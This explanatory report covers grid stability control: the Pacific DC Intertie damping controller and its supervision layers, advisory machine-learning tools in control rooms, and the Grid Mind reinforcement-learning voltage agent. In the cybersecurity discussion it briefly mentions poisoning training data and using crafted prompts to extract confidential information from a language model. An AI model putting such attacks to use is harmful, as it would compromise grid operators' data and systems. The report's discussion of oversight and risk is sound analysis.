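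The reply is convincing for interactions that show up in the studies, but weaker for combinations of outages and flows that nobody thought to simulate. The single-component tests do not cover two schemes that each work correctly but do harm together. The checks also apply only to equipment that meets the definition of a RAS. WECC's *RASRS Open Minutes* (2023) record that engineers discussed what counts as a RAS, and how to decide who is responsible for it, on both days of a November meeting.

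## Damping control on the Pacific DC Intertie

A remedial action scheme usually acts once, in a fraction of a second, but some disturbances last much longer and need a control that keeps adjusting its output until they die away. From 2013 to 2019, Sandia National Laboratories, Montana Technological University and the Bonneville Power Administration developed such a control for the western grid. (Bonneville is the federal agency that sells power from 31 dams in the Pacific Northwest and runs much of the region's high-voltage network.) The controller used measurements from distant substations to adjust the power on a large direct-current line 60 times a second. It did well in field tests, but it probably never entered routine service.

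### How regions swing against each other

An inter-area oscillation occurs when generators in one region swing against those in another. A grid has several natural patterns of swinging, called modes, each with its own frequency and grouping of regions. *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) lists five main modes in the western grid, at frequencies from about 0.2 to 0.8 hertz. The most troublesome is North-South B, which completes a swing roughly every 2.5 seconds. In this mode Alberta swings against British Columbia and the north-western states, which in turn swing against the southern states.

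The damping ratio measures how quickly a swing dies away. At 10 per cent, each swing is about 53 per cent as large as the one before. At 3 per cent, it is 83 per cent as large. At zero the swings continue indefinitely, and below zero they grow. Poorly damped oscillations contributed to the breakup of the western grid in August 1996. According to PNNL, about 7.5 million customers lost power, for periods ranging from a few minutes to six hours.

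A small fault can also drive a mode from outside. Engineers call this a forced oscillation. Bonneville Power Administration's *Synchrophasor Technology at BPA* (2019) gives an example from 30 November 2005, when an unstable steam supply at a plant in Alberta made its output oscillate by 20 megawatts. The frequency, about 0.28 hertz, was close to that of a natural mode, and the flow on the California–Oregon Intertie oscillated by 160 megawatts.

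System operators mainly guard against such swings by keeping flows well below what the lines could otherwise carry. Since October 2013 Bonneville's control room has also had an alarm that scans more than 100 signals for growing or sustained oscillations. The cause can still be hard to recognise. When power began to oscillate at the Boundary hydroelectric plant while two nearby lines were out of service, the plant's owner suspected AGC, reduced output and restarted the AGC software. The oscillation came back as soon as output rose again. Reducing the flow was an effective remedy, but a person can't time adjustments to counteract a swing that reverses every second or so.

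### The controller of the 1970s

A direct-current line can apply that push because its electronic converters can change the power it carries almost immediately. The Pacific DC Intertie runs 846 miles from the Washington–Oregon border to the Los Angeles area, parallel to the alternating-current lines, and can carry about 3,100 megawatts. When generators in the north run slightly ahead of those in the south, sending more power south over the DC line slows the northern generators and lets the southern ones catch up.

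Bonneville's engineers designed and tested a controller on this principle in 1975. They had no fast measurements from distant places, so they used the locally measured rate of change of power on the parallel AC lines. The controller damped the slow swings as intended. But it worsened a faster oscillation between British Columbia and the United States (Schoenwald and Wilches-Bernal, 2018, *Real-Time Damping Control Using PMU Feedback*).

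The trouble was timing, because power flow at one place reflects several modes at once and an adjustment that opposes one of them may reinforce another. Later analysis traced the fault to a right-half-plane zero. As engineers raise the gain of a feedback loop (the strength of its response), its modes move towards its zeros, and a zero in the right half-plane draws a mode towards instability. Raising the gain to get more damping would therefore have made the side effect worse. *PDCI Damping Controller Summary of Project Achievements* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) names this flaw, together with the lack of wide-area measurements, as a primary reason why nobody considered the control for production.

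Bonneville returned to the idea in 2007, after several episodes of low damping. By then it had phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that report voltage, current and frequency many times a second with satellite-synchronised time stamps. Their data, called synchrophasors, let a controller compare measurements taken at two distant places at the same instant. Engineers could choose a signal that followed the north-south swing closely and lacked the local signal's flaw.

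### The control law

The new controller changes the DC line's power in proportion to a difference in frequency:

ΔP = K × (f_north − f_south)

ΔP is the extra power sent south in megawatts, K is the gain, and the frequencies are in millihertz (thousandths of a hertz). With a gain of 10 megawatts per millihertz, the controller sends an extra 50 megawatts south when the north's frequency is 5 millihertz higher than the south's. If the south's frequency is higher, ΔP is negative and the line sends less power south. The controller can add or subtract at most 125 megawatts, about 4 per cent of the line's capacity. At this gain, it reaches that limit when the frequencies differ by 12.5 millihertz, and a larger difference does not change the power any further.

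Using a frequency difference also keeps the controller from interfering with governors and AGC. If the loss of a generator lowers frequency by 50 millihertz everywhere, the difference is zero and the controller does nothing.

The northern measurement comes from John Day, near the northern end of the DC line, and the southern one from Malin, near the California–Oregon Intertie. Earlier studies had found that measuring at the DC line's southern end instead of Malin would work better, but the team chose Malin to stay within Bonneville's territory.

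The choice of gain depends largely on timing. *The Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller* (Pierre, Wilches-Bernal and colleagues, 2018) reports an average delay of 82 milliseconds between a measurement and the resulting action. That is about 3 per cent of a cycle at 0.4 hertz, but a third of a cycle at 4 hertz. The converters also have a natural oscillation near 4 hertz, and too high a gain makes the DC line ring at that frequency.

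Schoenwald and colleagues estimated that the loop would become unstable at a gain of about 28 megawatts per millihertz. They wanted a safety factor of at least two, which limits the gain to 14, and they recommended 9 to 12. Six months earlier, Schoenwald and Wilches-Bernal had suggested 12 to 15 as the best range. The final range provides less damping but a larger safety margin.

### From open-loop measurements to closed-loop tests

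Before the team let the controller act, engineers made nearly 100 open-loop measurements, starting in 2009. In each one, they added a small known signal to the DC line's power and recorded how the grid responded. They used the response to calculate whether the controller would have adjusted the power at the right moment. Every calculation indicated that the controller would add damping to any mode between 0.1 and 1 hertz that the DC line could influence.

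The prototype then ran in shadow mode at Bonneville's synchrophasor laboratory. It processed live data and recorded the commands it would have sent, but it had no connection to the line.

The first closed-loop test was on 28 September 2016, with a gain of 6 and a limit of 35 megawatts. The team raised these to 9 and 50 megawatts later that day, and to 12 and the full 125 megawatts the next day. Further tests in May 2017 and May 2018 included short runs at gains of 18 and 21, well above the eventual maximum gain.

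To produce a swing, the team switched on the Chief Joseph brake, a 1,400-megawatt resistor in central Washington, for half a second. Each pair of tests consisted of one with the controller connected and one without, a few minutes apart. The table gives the estimated damping of North-South B in each pair.

| Date | Gain (MW per mHz) | Damping without control | Damping with control | Change (percentage points) |
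|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9 | 11.7% | 16.1% | +4.4 |
| September 2016 | 12 | 12.7% | 17.8% | +5.1 |
| May 2017 | 9 | 13.1% | 14.4% | +1.3 |
| May 2017 | 12 | 13.3% | 16.1% | +2.8 |
| May 2018 | 9 | 9.8% | 15.8% | +6.0 |
| May 2018 | 15 | 10.2% | 16.1% | +5.9 |

Damping improved in every test. In the best case, each swing was about 37 per cent as large as the one before, compared with 54 per cent without the controller. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since a gain of 9 added 1.3 percentage points of damping in one year and 6.0 in another. The estimate for a single test also depends on the analysis. Schoenwald and Wilches-Bernal calculated an improvement of 4.5 points for the May 2018 test at a gain of 9. In theory, higher gain should increase damping, but six pairs of noisy measurements are too few to confirm this.

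A more serious limitation is that the grid was already well damped. *Open-Loop Testing Results for the Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller* (Pierre, Wilches-Bernal and colleagues, 2017) describes the conditions during the early closed-loop tests as "very well-behaved". The evidence for a grid close to instability comes from simulation. In one simulated case, Alberta separated from British Columbia. The resulting swing showed no noticeable decay after seven cycles without the controller, but fell by half in two cycles with it. Field evidence would have been hard to get, because few system operators would create such conditions on a real grid to test a prototype.

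The team also looked for a repeat of the 1970s failure. The controller had no visible effect on the Montana mode, and it slightly reduced the swing near 0.8 hertz associated with British Columbia. Damping of the slower north-south mode, near 0.25 hertz, was slightly worse in two tests, better in one and unchanged in two. Schoenwald and colleagues attribute the differences to other changes on the grid. *Design of the Pacific DC Intertie Wide Area Damping Controller* (Pierre, Wilches-Bernal and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the controller had no adverse effect in any test. That seems fair, although the measurements can't rule out a small adverse effect.

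Tests with forced oscillations gave a clearer result. The team injected steady oscillations through the DC line with the controller on and off. Wilches-Bernal, Pierre and colleagues report in *Forced Oscillations in the Western Interconnection with the Pacific DC Intertie* that the controller reduced the oscillations substantially at 0.4 hertz and slightly at 1 hertz. It amplified them slightly at 3 and 5 hertz, as expected from the DC line's dynamics. Schoenwald and colleagues consider the amplification of little concern because oscillations that fast don't travel far from their source.

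### A month unattended

The team had planned to leave the controller running by itself in June 2017, but cancelled that trial to give Bonneville more time for simulations. A four-week trial began on 24 May 2018, with no member of the team at the converter station. During the trial, the controller could add or subtract at most 25 megawatts.

The controller responded as designed to several disturbances during the month. Part of the DC line tripped and restarted on 1 June and 11 June, and the grid's frequency dropped on 21 June, probably because a generator failed. The team compared the 11 June event with a similar trip on 6 May, when the controller was disconnected, and found no dramatic improvement in damping, which is unsurprising because the controller's limit was a fifth of the usual one. The trial was good evidence that the equipment could run safely without supervision, but it added little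 evidence about how much the controller would help in a serious disturbance.

### What "do no harm" required

The team required the controller to "do no harm", meaning that it must not destabilise any mode, worsen the first large swing after a fault, or interfere with frequency regulation. The control law fits on one line, so most of the engineering went into deciding when to stop the controller. *Supervisory System for a Wide Area Damping Controller Using PDCI Modulation*, by Pierre, Elliott and colleagues, describes three layers of supervision.

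The fastest layer checks every set of measurements. Four PMUs in the north and four in the south give 16 possible pairs, and the controller runs a separate copy of the calculation for each. The copies do not vote, as the channels of some remedial action schemes do. The software uses the highest-priority pair that passes its checks and disables a copy if:

- a PMU reports a fault or has lost accurate satellite time;
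- the same data keep repeating, which means the stream has stopped;
- data arrive too late or out of order, or one site's delay is much longer than the other's;
- the frequencies or the voltage angle between the sites are far from normal, for instance if frequency is below 59 hertz.

If all 16 copies fail, the controller stops until one becomes valid again. It also stops if it detects a sustained oscillation above 1 hertz, where its response could make matters worse.

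A second computer runs checks that need more time. It compares the power the controller requested with the power that flowed on the DC line. It also adds a small test signal to check whether the loop's timing is still right. This test takes an estimated one to three minutes, so it could detect a gradual drift but would be too slow to catch a sudden change. Because the comparison uses the controller's effects and not its formula, engineers could use a similar monitor with a learned controller.

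The third layer is a separate watchdog circuit, which receives a regular pulse from each computer. If either pulse stops, or someone presses the emergency button, a relay disconnects the controller. Starting the controller requires a physical key.

Abruptly removing 125 megawatts might start a new swing, so the controller ramps its command down to zero at a set rate when it disconnects. The watchdog circuit does the same in hardware. The controller reconnects only when its command is close to zero.

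After the controller is disconnected, the DC line goes back to carrying its scheduled power. This is safe as long as the grid doesn't depend on the extra damping. But one of the main arguments for the project was that better damping might let more power flow over the California–Oregon Intertie. If Bonneville had raised the limit for that reason, losing the controller during a disturbance could have left the lines carrying more than was safe, and several of the checks switch the controller off in such abnormal conditions. Control-room operators would have needed a lower limit to fall back on, as they do when a remedial action scheme is out of service, and they might have had very little time to reduce the flow to it.

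### After the tests

The developers had expected to move faster. In early project slides, Bonneville Power Administration planned for the controller to reach technology readiness level 9, the top of the scale, by the end of the second phase, which finished in September 2017. In May 2019, the final test report still described permanent operation as a future possibility. That October, Bonneville listed the controller as a research project.

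There is no public sign that the controller has been in routine service since then. A Bonneville Power Administration web page lists closed-loop test plans only for 2016 and 2018, while another series of grid tests on the same page continues to 2025. This is consistent with the project having ended after the demonstration, but the evidence is indirect, because a controller in service might not need further test plans.

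Bonneville does not appear to have published a reason. Cybersecurity approval was one remaining hurdle. Sandia National Laboratories' *Executive Summary to PDCI Oscillation Damping Controller Software Documentation* (2018) explains that the full documentation was meant to help the controller comply with NERC's critical infrastructure standards. The lack of tests under stress may also have mattered, since the financial benefit depended on raising a transfer limit, which the available results would hardly have justified.

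A general reluctance to let synchrophasors control equipment is a less likely explanation, because Bonneville had already done so. Its wide-area voltage scheme uses PMU data from several substations to assess the risk of instability, then switches capacitors and reactors. According to Bonneville Power Administration (2018), this takes less than half a second. WECC first approved the scheme for a backup role, as a safety net, in 2015. It has been in service since spring 2017, and in 2018 WECC approved it for a larger role as a wide-area protection scheme. The voltage scheme may have been easier to accept because it acts only when voltage stability is at risk, whereas the damping controller would have adjusted a 3,100-megawatt line around the clock.

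### China and Norway

China Southern Power Grid went further by building a system that coordinates several DC lines to damp oscillations. Its network sends power from west to east over more than 1,000 kilometres on parallel AC and DC lines. Slides published by NASPI (2011), a North American synchrophasor forum, show an oscillation there of more than 230 megawatts that lasted over six minutes. *Operation and Evaluation of the Coordinated HVDC Damping Control System*, by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2011) at the company's dispatch centre, reviews how the system had responded since entering operation and how dispatchers should run it in normal and emergency conditions.

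This contradicts the Sandia team's statement that, to its knowledge, nobody else had built and operated a wide-area damping system. The team's narrower claim, to the first successful demonstration in North America, is easier to defend. The Chinese evidence is from 2011 and does not show whether the system is still running. A 2018 survey by Elizondo, Fan and colleagues, *Interarea Oscillation Damping Control Using High-Voltage DC Transmission*, found practical uses of the technique on DC lines with two terminals, but only research on lines with more.

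The Hasle substation in Norway has a static var compensator, a device that adjusts reactive power quickly to control voltage. Under local control, it has also damped oscillations on a heavily used line to Sweden since 1985, according to its manufacturer, ABB. *Wide-Area Power Oscillation Damper Implementation and Testing in the Norwegian Transmission Network* (Uhlén, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2012) reports a later field trial at Hasle of a version that used voltage angles from two distant places. The paper does not show that this wide-area version entered permanent service.

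In a Norwegian design presented at NASPI (2010), the equipment returns to its local damper whenever the remote data fail validation, so a communications failure reduces performance somewhat but leaves a proven control in place. Bonneville's controller had no such fallback, because the local signal on the Pacific intertie had destabilised another mode.

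## Machine-learning advice in control rooms and why it stays advisory

Engineers could estimate when Bonneville's damping controller would become unstable, but they can rarely do that for a learned model. The learned models in control rooms today mostly forecast, sort or suggest, and a person decides what to do.

In a November 2024 white paper, NERC described three modes in which control rooms might use machine learning. In decision support, the software informs the operator, as a co-pilot it shares the work, and in active control it acts on the grid itself. NERC holds that the operator should have the final input. Taken literally, that is stricter than the way AGC works, since nobody approves its individual signals.

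It is hard to tell how many control rooms use these tools. NERC's survey had only 47 respondents. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* summarises the work of C2.42, a working group of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers. The group surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, but it did so between late 2022 and early 2023, before most of the language-model tools described below existed.

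### Forecasts and the dispatch they shape

System operators have gone furthest with forecasting. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), a brief on a meeting of six system operators from Europe, Australia and the United States, reports that most were exploring machine learning to forecast generation and set reserves.

ERCOT has built two forecasting tools. One estimates how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, in total and battery by battery, and the other estimates how much power large flexible customers will use. Both update every hour, forecasting the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the forecasts of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network produces an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff see the results in a web-based analysis tool. A forecast that the batteries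 will be nearly empty by evening might prompt someone to look for other capacity, but the forecasting tools cannot charge a battery or call on a power plant.

Forecasts of load, wind and solar output have more influence, because dispatch software uses them as inputs. If a load forecast is 20 megawatts too high, SCED schedules 20 megawatts of extra generation, just as it would if an operator had added that amount, and AGC has to remove it when the demand does not appear. Control-room operators can adjust the total forecast, as California's did for years, but nobody approves each value. A model that forecasts the output of 200 wind farms for a dispatch program that runs every five minutes supplies 57,600 values a day.

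If the base points also go out without anyone approving them, as ERCOT's published rules allow, the model's forecast can change a plant's output without human approval at any step. The model is advisory in that it sends no command to a generator, but its effect on the grid is closer to AGC's, because the forecast takes effect unless someone intervenes.

Australia's system operator, AEMO, goes further by letting a learned estimate set the reserve requirement. Its Forecast Uncertainty Measure uses the weather, the time of day, the season and past data to estimate how wrong the forecasts could be. According to ISON, this estimate overrides the traditional N-2 requirement, which covers the loss of two elements, when the estimated uncertainty is larger. If the traditional requirement were 1,400 megawatts, an estimate of 1,800 would raise it to 1,800, while an estimate of 1,000 would leave it at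 1,400. The learned model can therefore raise the requirement above the traditional level but never lower it below that level, which seems a sensible way to give the model some authority. A bad estimate could still waste money on unneeded reserve, or fail to raise the requirement on a day when the traditional rule sets it too low.

System operators seem fairly comfortable with the influence of forecasts, probably because the errors show up quickly. Measurements of actual demand and wind output arrive within minutes or hours, so staff can score thousands of forecasts a week. SCED also enforces line limits whatever the forecast is, and the next run can correct a mistake. Errors become dangerous when many forecasts share them. If a weather front arrives early, for instance, every wind farm in a region may fall short of its forecast at once, and the total shortage could exceed the reserve.

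### Screening, alarms and suggested remedies

Learned models have made less progress in contingency screening, which picks out the failures that need a full calculation. ERCOT limits the scope of its real-time studies because the optimisation takes so long, and it lists machine learning as a possible way to widen them. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory made a similar case in July 2026 at the summit of a US Department of Energy research programme. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports his claim that operators evaluate only a handful of the billions of scenarios they might face. His teams have trained models on voltages, power and frequency to estimate outcomes without solving each case from scratch. He cited a thousandfold speed-up, but it was for studies of new data-centre connections, which are planning work, so it doesn't show how reliably such a model would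 find a dangerous contingency in a control room.

The two kinds of screening error have very different consequences. Suppose a learned screen receives 10,000 combinations of failures and passes 200 to a conventional calculation. If one of the 200 is harmless, the calculation rules it out, which wastes only a little computing time. But if the screen drops a dangerous combination, nobody calculates that case and the control-room operator never sees it. A screen, like a forecast, can therefore affect decisions without recommending anything.

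Alarm tools have a similar weakness, even though they only provide information and leave a person to work out the remedy. An operator in a hurry may read only the alarms at the top of the list, so a bad ranking could hide the one that matters. One such tool is aLLarMa, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is free to test and lets control-room staff ask questions about alarms in plain English. According to EPRI (2026), it also ranks the critical alarms, analyses past patterns, relates alarms to network elements, and produces summaries and charts. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes another, SEA-IT, a dashboard from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Its language model runs on the premises, so alarm data need not go to an outside service.

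A tool can also detect an anomaly without showing how to respond to it. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a PJM project that looked for anomalies in demand at individual points on the grid. The team could watch anomalies appear as a storm crossed an area, but the results gave no guidance on how to respond, and PJM ended the project. ERCOT may have a better use for the technique. It found that incorrect SCED inputs caused most of its pricing anomalies, and that its rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months. It is developing a tool that compares inputs with prices to find the cause. The output goes to the market validation team, whose obvious next step is to correct the data.

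A few tools do recommend actions. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has put a tool called GridOptions into its control room to give operators context and recommendations for relieving congestion. One remedy is to reconnect the lines within a substation so that power takes a different route, which is usually much cheaper than paying plants to change their output. GridOptions only advises, and the operator must carry out any change. Among the six system operators that met in 2024, topology optimisation was still a subject for research.

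PJM has studied a tool for the harder decision of whose power to cut. During a severe windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers before a further failure could start a cascade. PJM's tools and procedures suited one contingency and one overloaded element at a time, but it faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several constraints. The proposed method uses optimisation to find how much load to cut to relieve all the constraints together. A machine-learning clustering method then offers alternative groups of local power lines that could provide the reduction.

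The method passed its tests, but Walter and colleagues report an internal discussion that suggested an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM issued it to a transmission owner. That seems a reasonable use of a person's time, because the plan would take effect within minutes rather than cycles, the operator could check it with a conventional power-flow calculation, and an error would black out the wrong neighbourhoods.

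### Language-model assistants

Most of the language-model assistants that system operators have tried work on documents. PJM loaded its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement into a chatbot and had a group of staff test it for several months. PJM found that the answers were imperfect but could save a lot of time. The chatbot could help someone find the rule for an emergency, but its documents don't describe the current state of the grid.

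California's system operator is trying a language model on requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan expect the pilot to speed up verification of these requests and give control-room operators a better view of planned work, if the prototype meets its targets. PJM had tried older machine-learning methods on a related task, using the text of outage tickets to predict when new equipment would be energised. Each company's tickets were worded differently and needed separate preparation, so PJM left the decision to people. Language models handle varied wording better, which may be why the idea looks more practical now.

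Argonne National Laboratory is developing assistants that do more than search. Its *GridMind* (unrelated to the voltage controller called Grid Mind) describes AI agents meant to bring together simulations that now require separate tools, such as reliability checks and contingency planning. An agent is a language model that can call other software and use the results to choose its next step. This is an advantage because the megawatt figures can come from a conventional solver instead of from text prediction. But Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that errors can accumulate as an agent repeats its cycle. For example, it might run the right simulation on the wrong line and then base several further steps on the result.

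ERCOT says language models could recommend load shedding in an emergency. It also lists their weaknesses, including little training data about power systems, a lack of safety guardrails and no grounding in physical principles. Those weaknesses would matter most in such an emergency. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test a possible remedy that combines a language model with explicit knowledge of how electricity flows. Its possible uses include planning power shut-offs during wildfires, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

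### The reasons system operators give

The simplest reason for keeping a person in charge is accountability, which has little to do with how a model works. If PJM orders a utility to disconnect customers, someone at PJM has to be able to defend the order, whether the plan came from a neural network or a spreadsheet. Who would be legally responsible for an action that no operator approved is a separate question. People can hardly defend a decision they do not understand, so the next reason is explainability, which applies much more to learned models.

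ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt these models partly because they are hard to interpret and explain. Walter and colleagues say this is because no explicit code lies behind the models' output. ERCOT hopes explanation methods will help. One of these, SHAP, divides a prediction among its inputs. If a model usually predicts 220 megawatts and today predicts 250, SHAP might attribute 25 of the extra 30 to the temperature and 5 to the hour. This could expose a forecast that depends on a faulty thermometer, but it would not establish that 250 is right.

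Explanation matters less when someone can check the answer another way. An engineer can test a proposed topology change in a power-flow program without knowing why the model produced it. An engineer has no equally quick way to check an alarm ranking, or a contingency that a screening tool left out. Lack of explainability is therefore a stronger objection to some advisory tools than to some possible automatic ones.

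Rare events are another common worry. Walter and colleagues argue that situations will arise that a model has not seen, and that people are then needed for judgement, especially in an emergency. PJM's windstorm was such a situation, but the existing tools did not fit it either, so ordinary software has the same problem. The engineers knew, though, that those tools were meant for single contingencies, whereas a learned model's answer may give no sign that the case is far from its training data.

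A learned model can also go wrong without any emergency, because the grid changes. During the pandemic restrictions of March to May 2020, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4 per cent, and patterns learned from earlier years no longer held. Walter and colleagues are less concerned with such sudden changes, which are obvious, than with gradual decline, where it is difficult to decide when to retrain a model or fall back on another system. An optimisation also gives worse results when its grid model is outdated, but an engineer can add a new line to that model and know what the change means. Retraining a neural network adjusts all of its numbers, so it may alter the network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the new line.

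Under NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, a change in a scheme's logic requires a new review. ERCOT expects that learned models will need continuous tuning because the grid changes, sometimes very fast. If a model had automatic authority, its owner would have to choose between reviewing every retrained version and running one that was going out of date. The choice is less difficult for an advisory tool because an operator can disregard bad output in the meantime.

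Most of the cybersecurity reasons apply to any new software. PJM worries about weak passwords, poor access control and vendors that cannot show they will protect confidential data. ERCOT has to comply with NERC's critical infrastructure standards, whose definitions may need revising before it can move important grid systems to the cloud. Machine learning makes this more pressing because it often needs a lot of computing power, which is expensive to buy for one's own premises. ERCOT adds that data nobody considered sensitive may need protection and backup once a critical decision depends on them. Two of PJM's concerns are specific to learned models. An attacker could corrupt the training data or use carefully written prompts to extract confidential information from a language model.

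PJM's record suggests that ordinary obstacles stop more projects than concerns particular to machine learning, such as explainability. Its model for forecasting power exchanges with neighbours did exceptionally well in tests on some interfaces, but no staff had time to maintain it. The demand-anomaly project gave results nobody could act on. The outage-ticket project needed too much text preparation, though PJM also worried about bias. Walter and colleagues don't cite a lack of explainability as the reason for ending any of the three. These small projects relied largely on volunteers, so they may be a poor guide to how a well-funded control-room system would fare, but they suggest that explainable models would not be enough to bring machine learning into routine use.

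Operators' past experience with other software matters too. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators by questionnaire. The respondents saw automation as essential but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because they had already had to deal with too many tools and outdated systems. Fifteen people can't represent a profession, but it is easy to see why operators with that experience might not welcome another tool.

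### Positions in 2026

Public statements from 2026 mostly support keeping a person in charge. Choi calls the control-room operator the "brain of the grid". Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, says the work with Amazon aims to "augment human oversight" without giving operators too much information. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a panel that the software vendor OATI convened in Montreal in 2026, warns that one wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. OATI sells such tools and is building California's maintenance prototype, so it has little reason to exaggerate the danger. Its warning also implies that advice can do serious harm when a person follows it.

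CIGRE's working group started from a related concern, citing warnings from finance, where machine learning is widespread, that people may rely on the technology too much and come to understand less about its effects. An approval step is weak protection if the person approving has stopped checking. Experiments can examine whether trust in the advice leads operators to do this.

Systems that go beyond advice are easier to find on local distribution grids, where a mistake affects fewer people. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* describes a German project at the utility Stadtwerk am See to develop learned controllers for low-voltage networks, which would reduce peaks and, if necessary, cut back generation. Jan Etzel, who runs the utility's grid operation, argues that power flows there are now too complicated for people to oversee, let alone control. The old case for relays was similar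 but rested on speed rather than complexity. So far the project has demonstrated control only in simulation, using data from an industrial estate, and many local grids lack the meters it would need. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy funded an EPRI project called a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", also for distribution grids.

Al-Refai and colleagues do not reject agents that act, but they find that power systems and other critical fields lack standard tests of trustworthiness, adequate human oversight and safety guarantees for unfamiliar conditions. They propose graded certification like that used in aviation, under which tools that could do more damage would presumably need stronger evidence.

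Even if people carefully approve every action in their own control room, AI advice could still lead them to act in ways that surprise neighbouring operators. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a working paper that used thousands of simulations to test what happens as the number of grid operators with AI gradually increases. The operators with AI began choosing from a much wider range of actions, the others struggled to interpret and respond to those actions, and the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Only simulations support this finding, and it may not hold on real grids.

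## Grid Mind and reinforcement learning for voltage control

Grid Mind is a project to have a learned model control transmission voltages. It comes from GEIRI North America, a California research institute of State Grid, China's largest grid company. In *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2020) called it a closed-loop control agent but also wrote that it would support grid operators. In the slide deck *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) wrote that the software would assist operators in the medium term and become the core of an operating "robot" in the long term.

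Every large generator has a regulator that holds the generator's voltage near a setpoint by changing its reactive power. The regulator acts without approval, but a person or a program has to choose the setpoint. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, observed that human operators do most transmission voltage control. A team led by Sun Hongbin at Tsinghua University had already installed automatic voltage control in China's grid, so Grid Mind was new mainly because it used a learned model.

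### From measurements to setpoints

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the original design. The agent receives a snapshot of the voltage and phase angle at each bus (a point where lines, generators or loads connect) and the active and reactive power on each line and transformer. It then chooses a voltage setpoint for each generator.

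Engineers usually give voltages "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 means 5 per cent above nominal. The first agent could set each generator only to 0.95, 0.975, 1.0, 1.025 or 1.05. With five generators, that would allow 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. According to Shi and Wang's slides, the agent for the small test grid chose from 120, the number of ways to arrange the five values without repeating any. It therefore could not set two generators to the same voltage, which an engineer might well want to do.

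The number of combinations grows too quickly for this approach to work on a large grid. Twelve generators would give about 244 million combinations, and Shi and Wang found that performance deteriorated even when the number rose from 625 to 3,125. Later versions therefore output a continuous value for each generator or plant.

### Reward and training

The original reward was high if every bus voltage was between 0.95 and 1.05, and low if any was outside that range. The agent received a large penalty if any voltage went below 0.8 or above 1.25, or if the power-flow calculation found no solution. The final score was the average over all the actions in an episode, which favoured quick repairs. An agent that scored −50 on its first action and 100 on its second would average 25, whereas one that fixed everything with its first action would get 100.

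The agent trained in PNNL's GridPACK simulator, which recalculated the flows after each choice of setpoints. An episode ended when the voltages were acceptable, the calculation failed or the agent ran out of attempts. The simulator calculated only the steady state after each action and left out the seconds in between.

At first the agent chose at random. In one version, the probability of a random choice started at 100 per cent and fell by a twentieth after each episode, so it was about 8 per cent after 50 episodes and 0.6 per cent after 100. The agent increasingly relied on a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward, Q, of each available action. After each action, training moves the estimate towards what actually happened:

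new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

### One step with numbers

A later version of the agent, for the Chinese province of Jiangsu, also tried to reduce line losses. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives its reward formula. When all voltages and flows are within limits and losses have fallen, the reward is 50 plus 10 for each percentage point of the reduction.

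Suppose demand is low at night and three 220-kilovolt substations are at 1.080, 1.065 and 1.050 per unit. The permitted range is 0.97 to 1.07, so the first voltage is too high. Losses are 20 megawatts. The agent lowers a nearby plant's setpoint from 1.06 to 1.03. The simulator calculates new voltages of 1.060, 1.050 and 1.040, and losses of 19.4 megawatts, 3 per cent lower. The reward is 50 + 3 × 10 = 80, and the episode ends.

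If a deep Q-network had estimated 60 for this action and α were 0.1, its new estimate would be 60 + 0.1 × (80 − 60) = 62. The formula has no term for future value because there is no next state. The Jiangsu agent used a different method, soft actor-critic, which chooses continuous setpoints and adds a bonus for varied behaviour so that the agent keeps exploring during training. Like a deep Q-network, it learned by comparing rewards with estimates.

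The same formula can rank outcomes strangely. Suppose one action leaves the first substation at 1.08. The formula multiplies its distances from the two limits, 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011, and divides by 100, so the penalty is 0.000011. (In kilovolts it would be about 0.5.) A second action brings every voltage within limits but raises losses by 2 per cent, which earns a reward of −100. As printed, the formula scores the first action higher, although most engineers would prefer the second. This may be a misprint, and the agent may rarely have faced this choice in training. But the agent learns from the score the software calculates, so a mistake in one coefficient can change what it learns.

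### The original tests

Diao, Wang and colleagues tested Grid Mind on a standard 14-bus model with five generators and 259 megawatts of demand, less than a single large power plant can supply. They created 10,000 conditions by varying each load between 80 and 120 per cent of its normal value. The agent needed two actions to correct the voltages in the eighth episode, but by the 5,000th it corrected six violations with one action.

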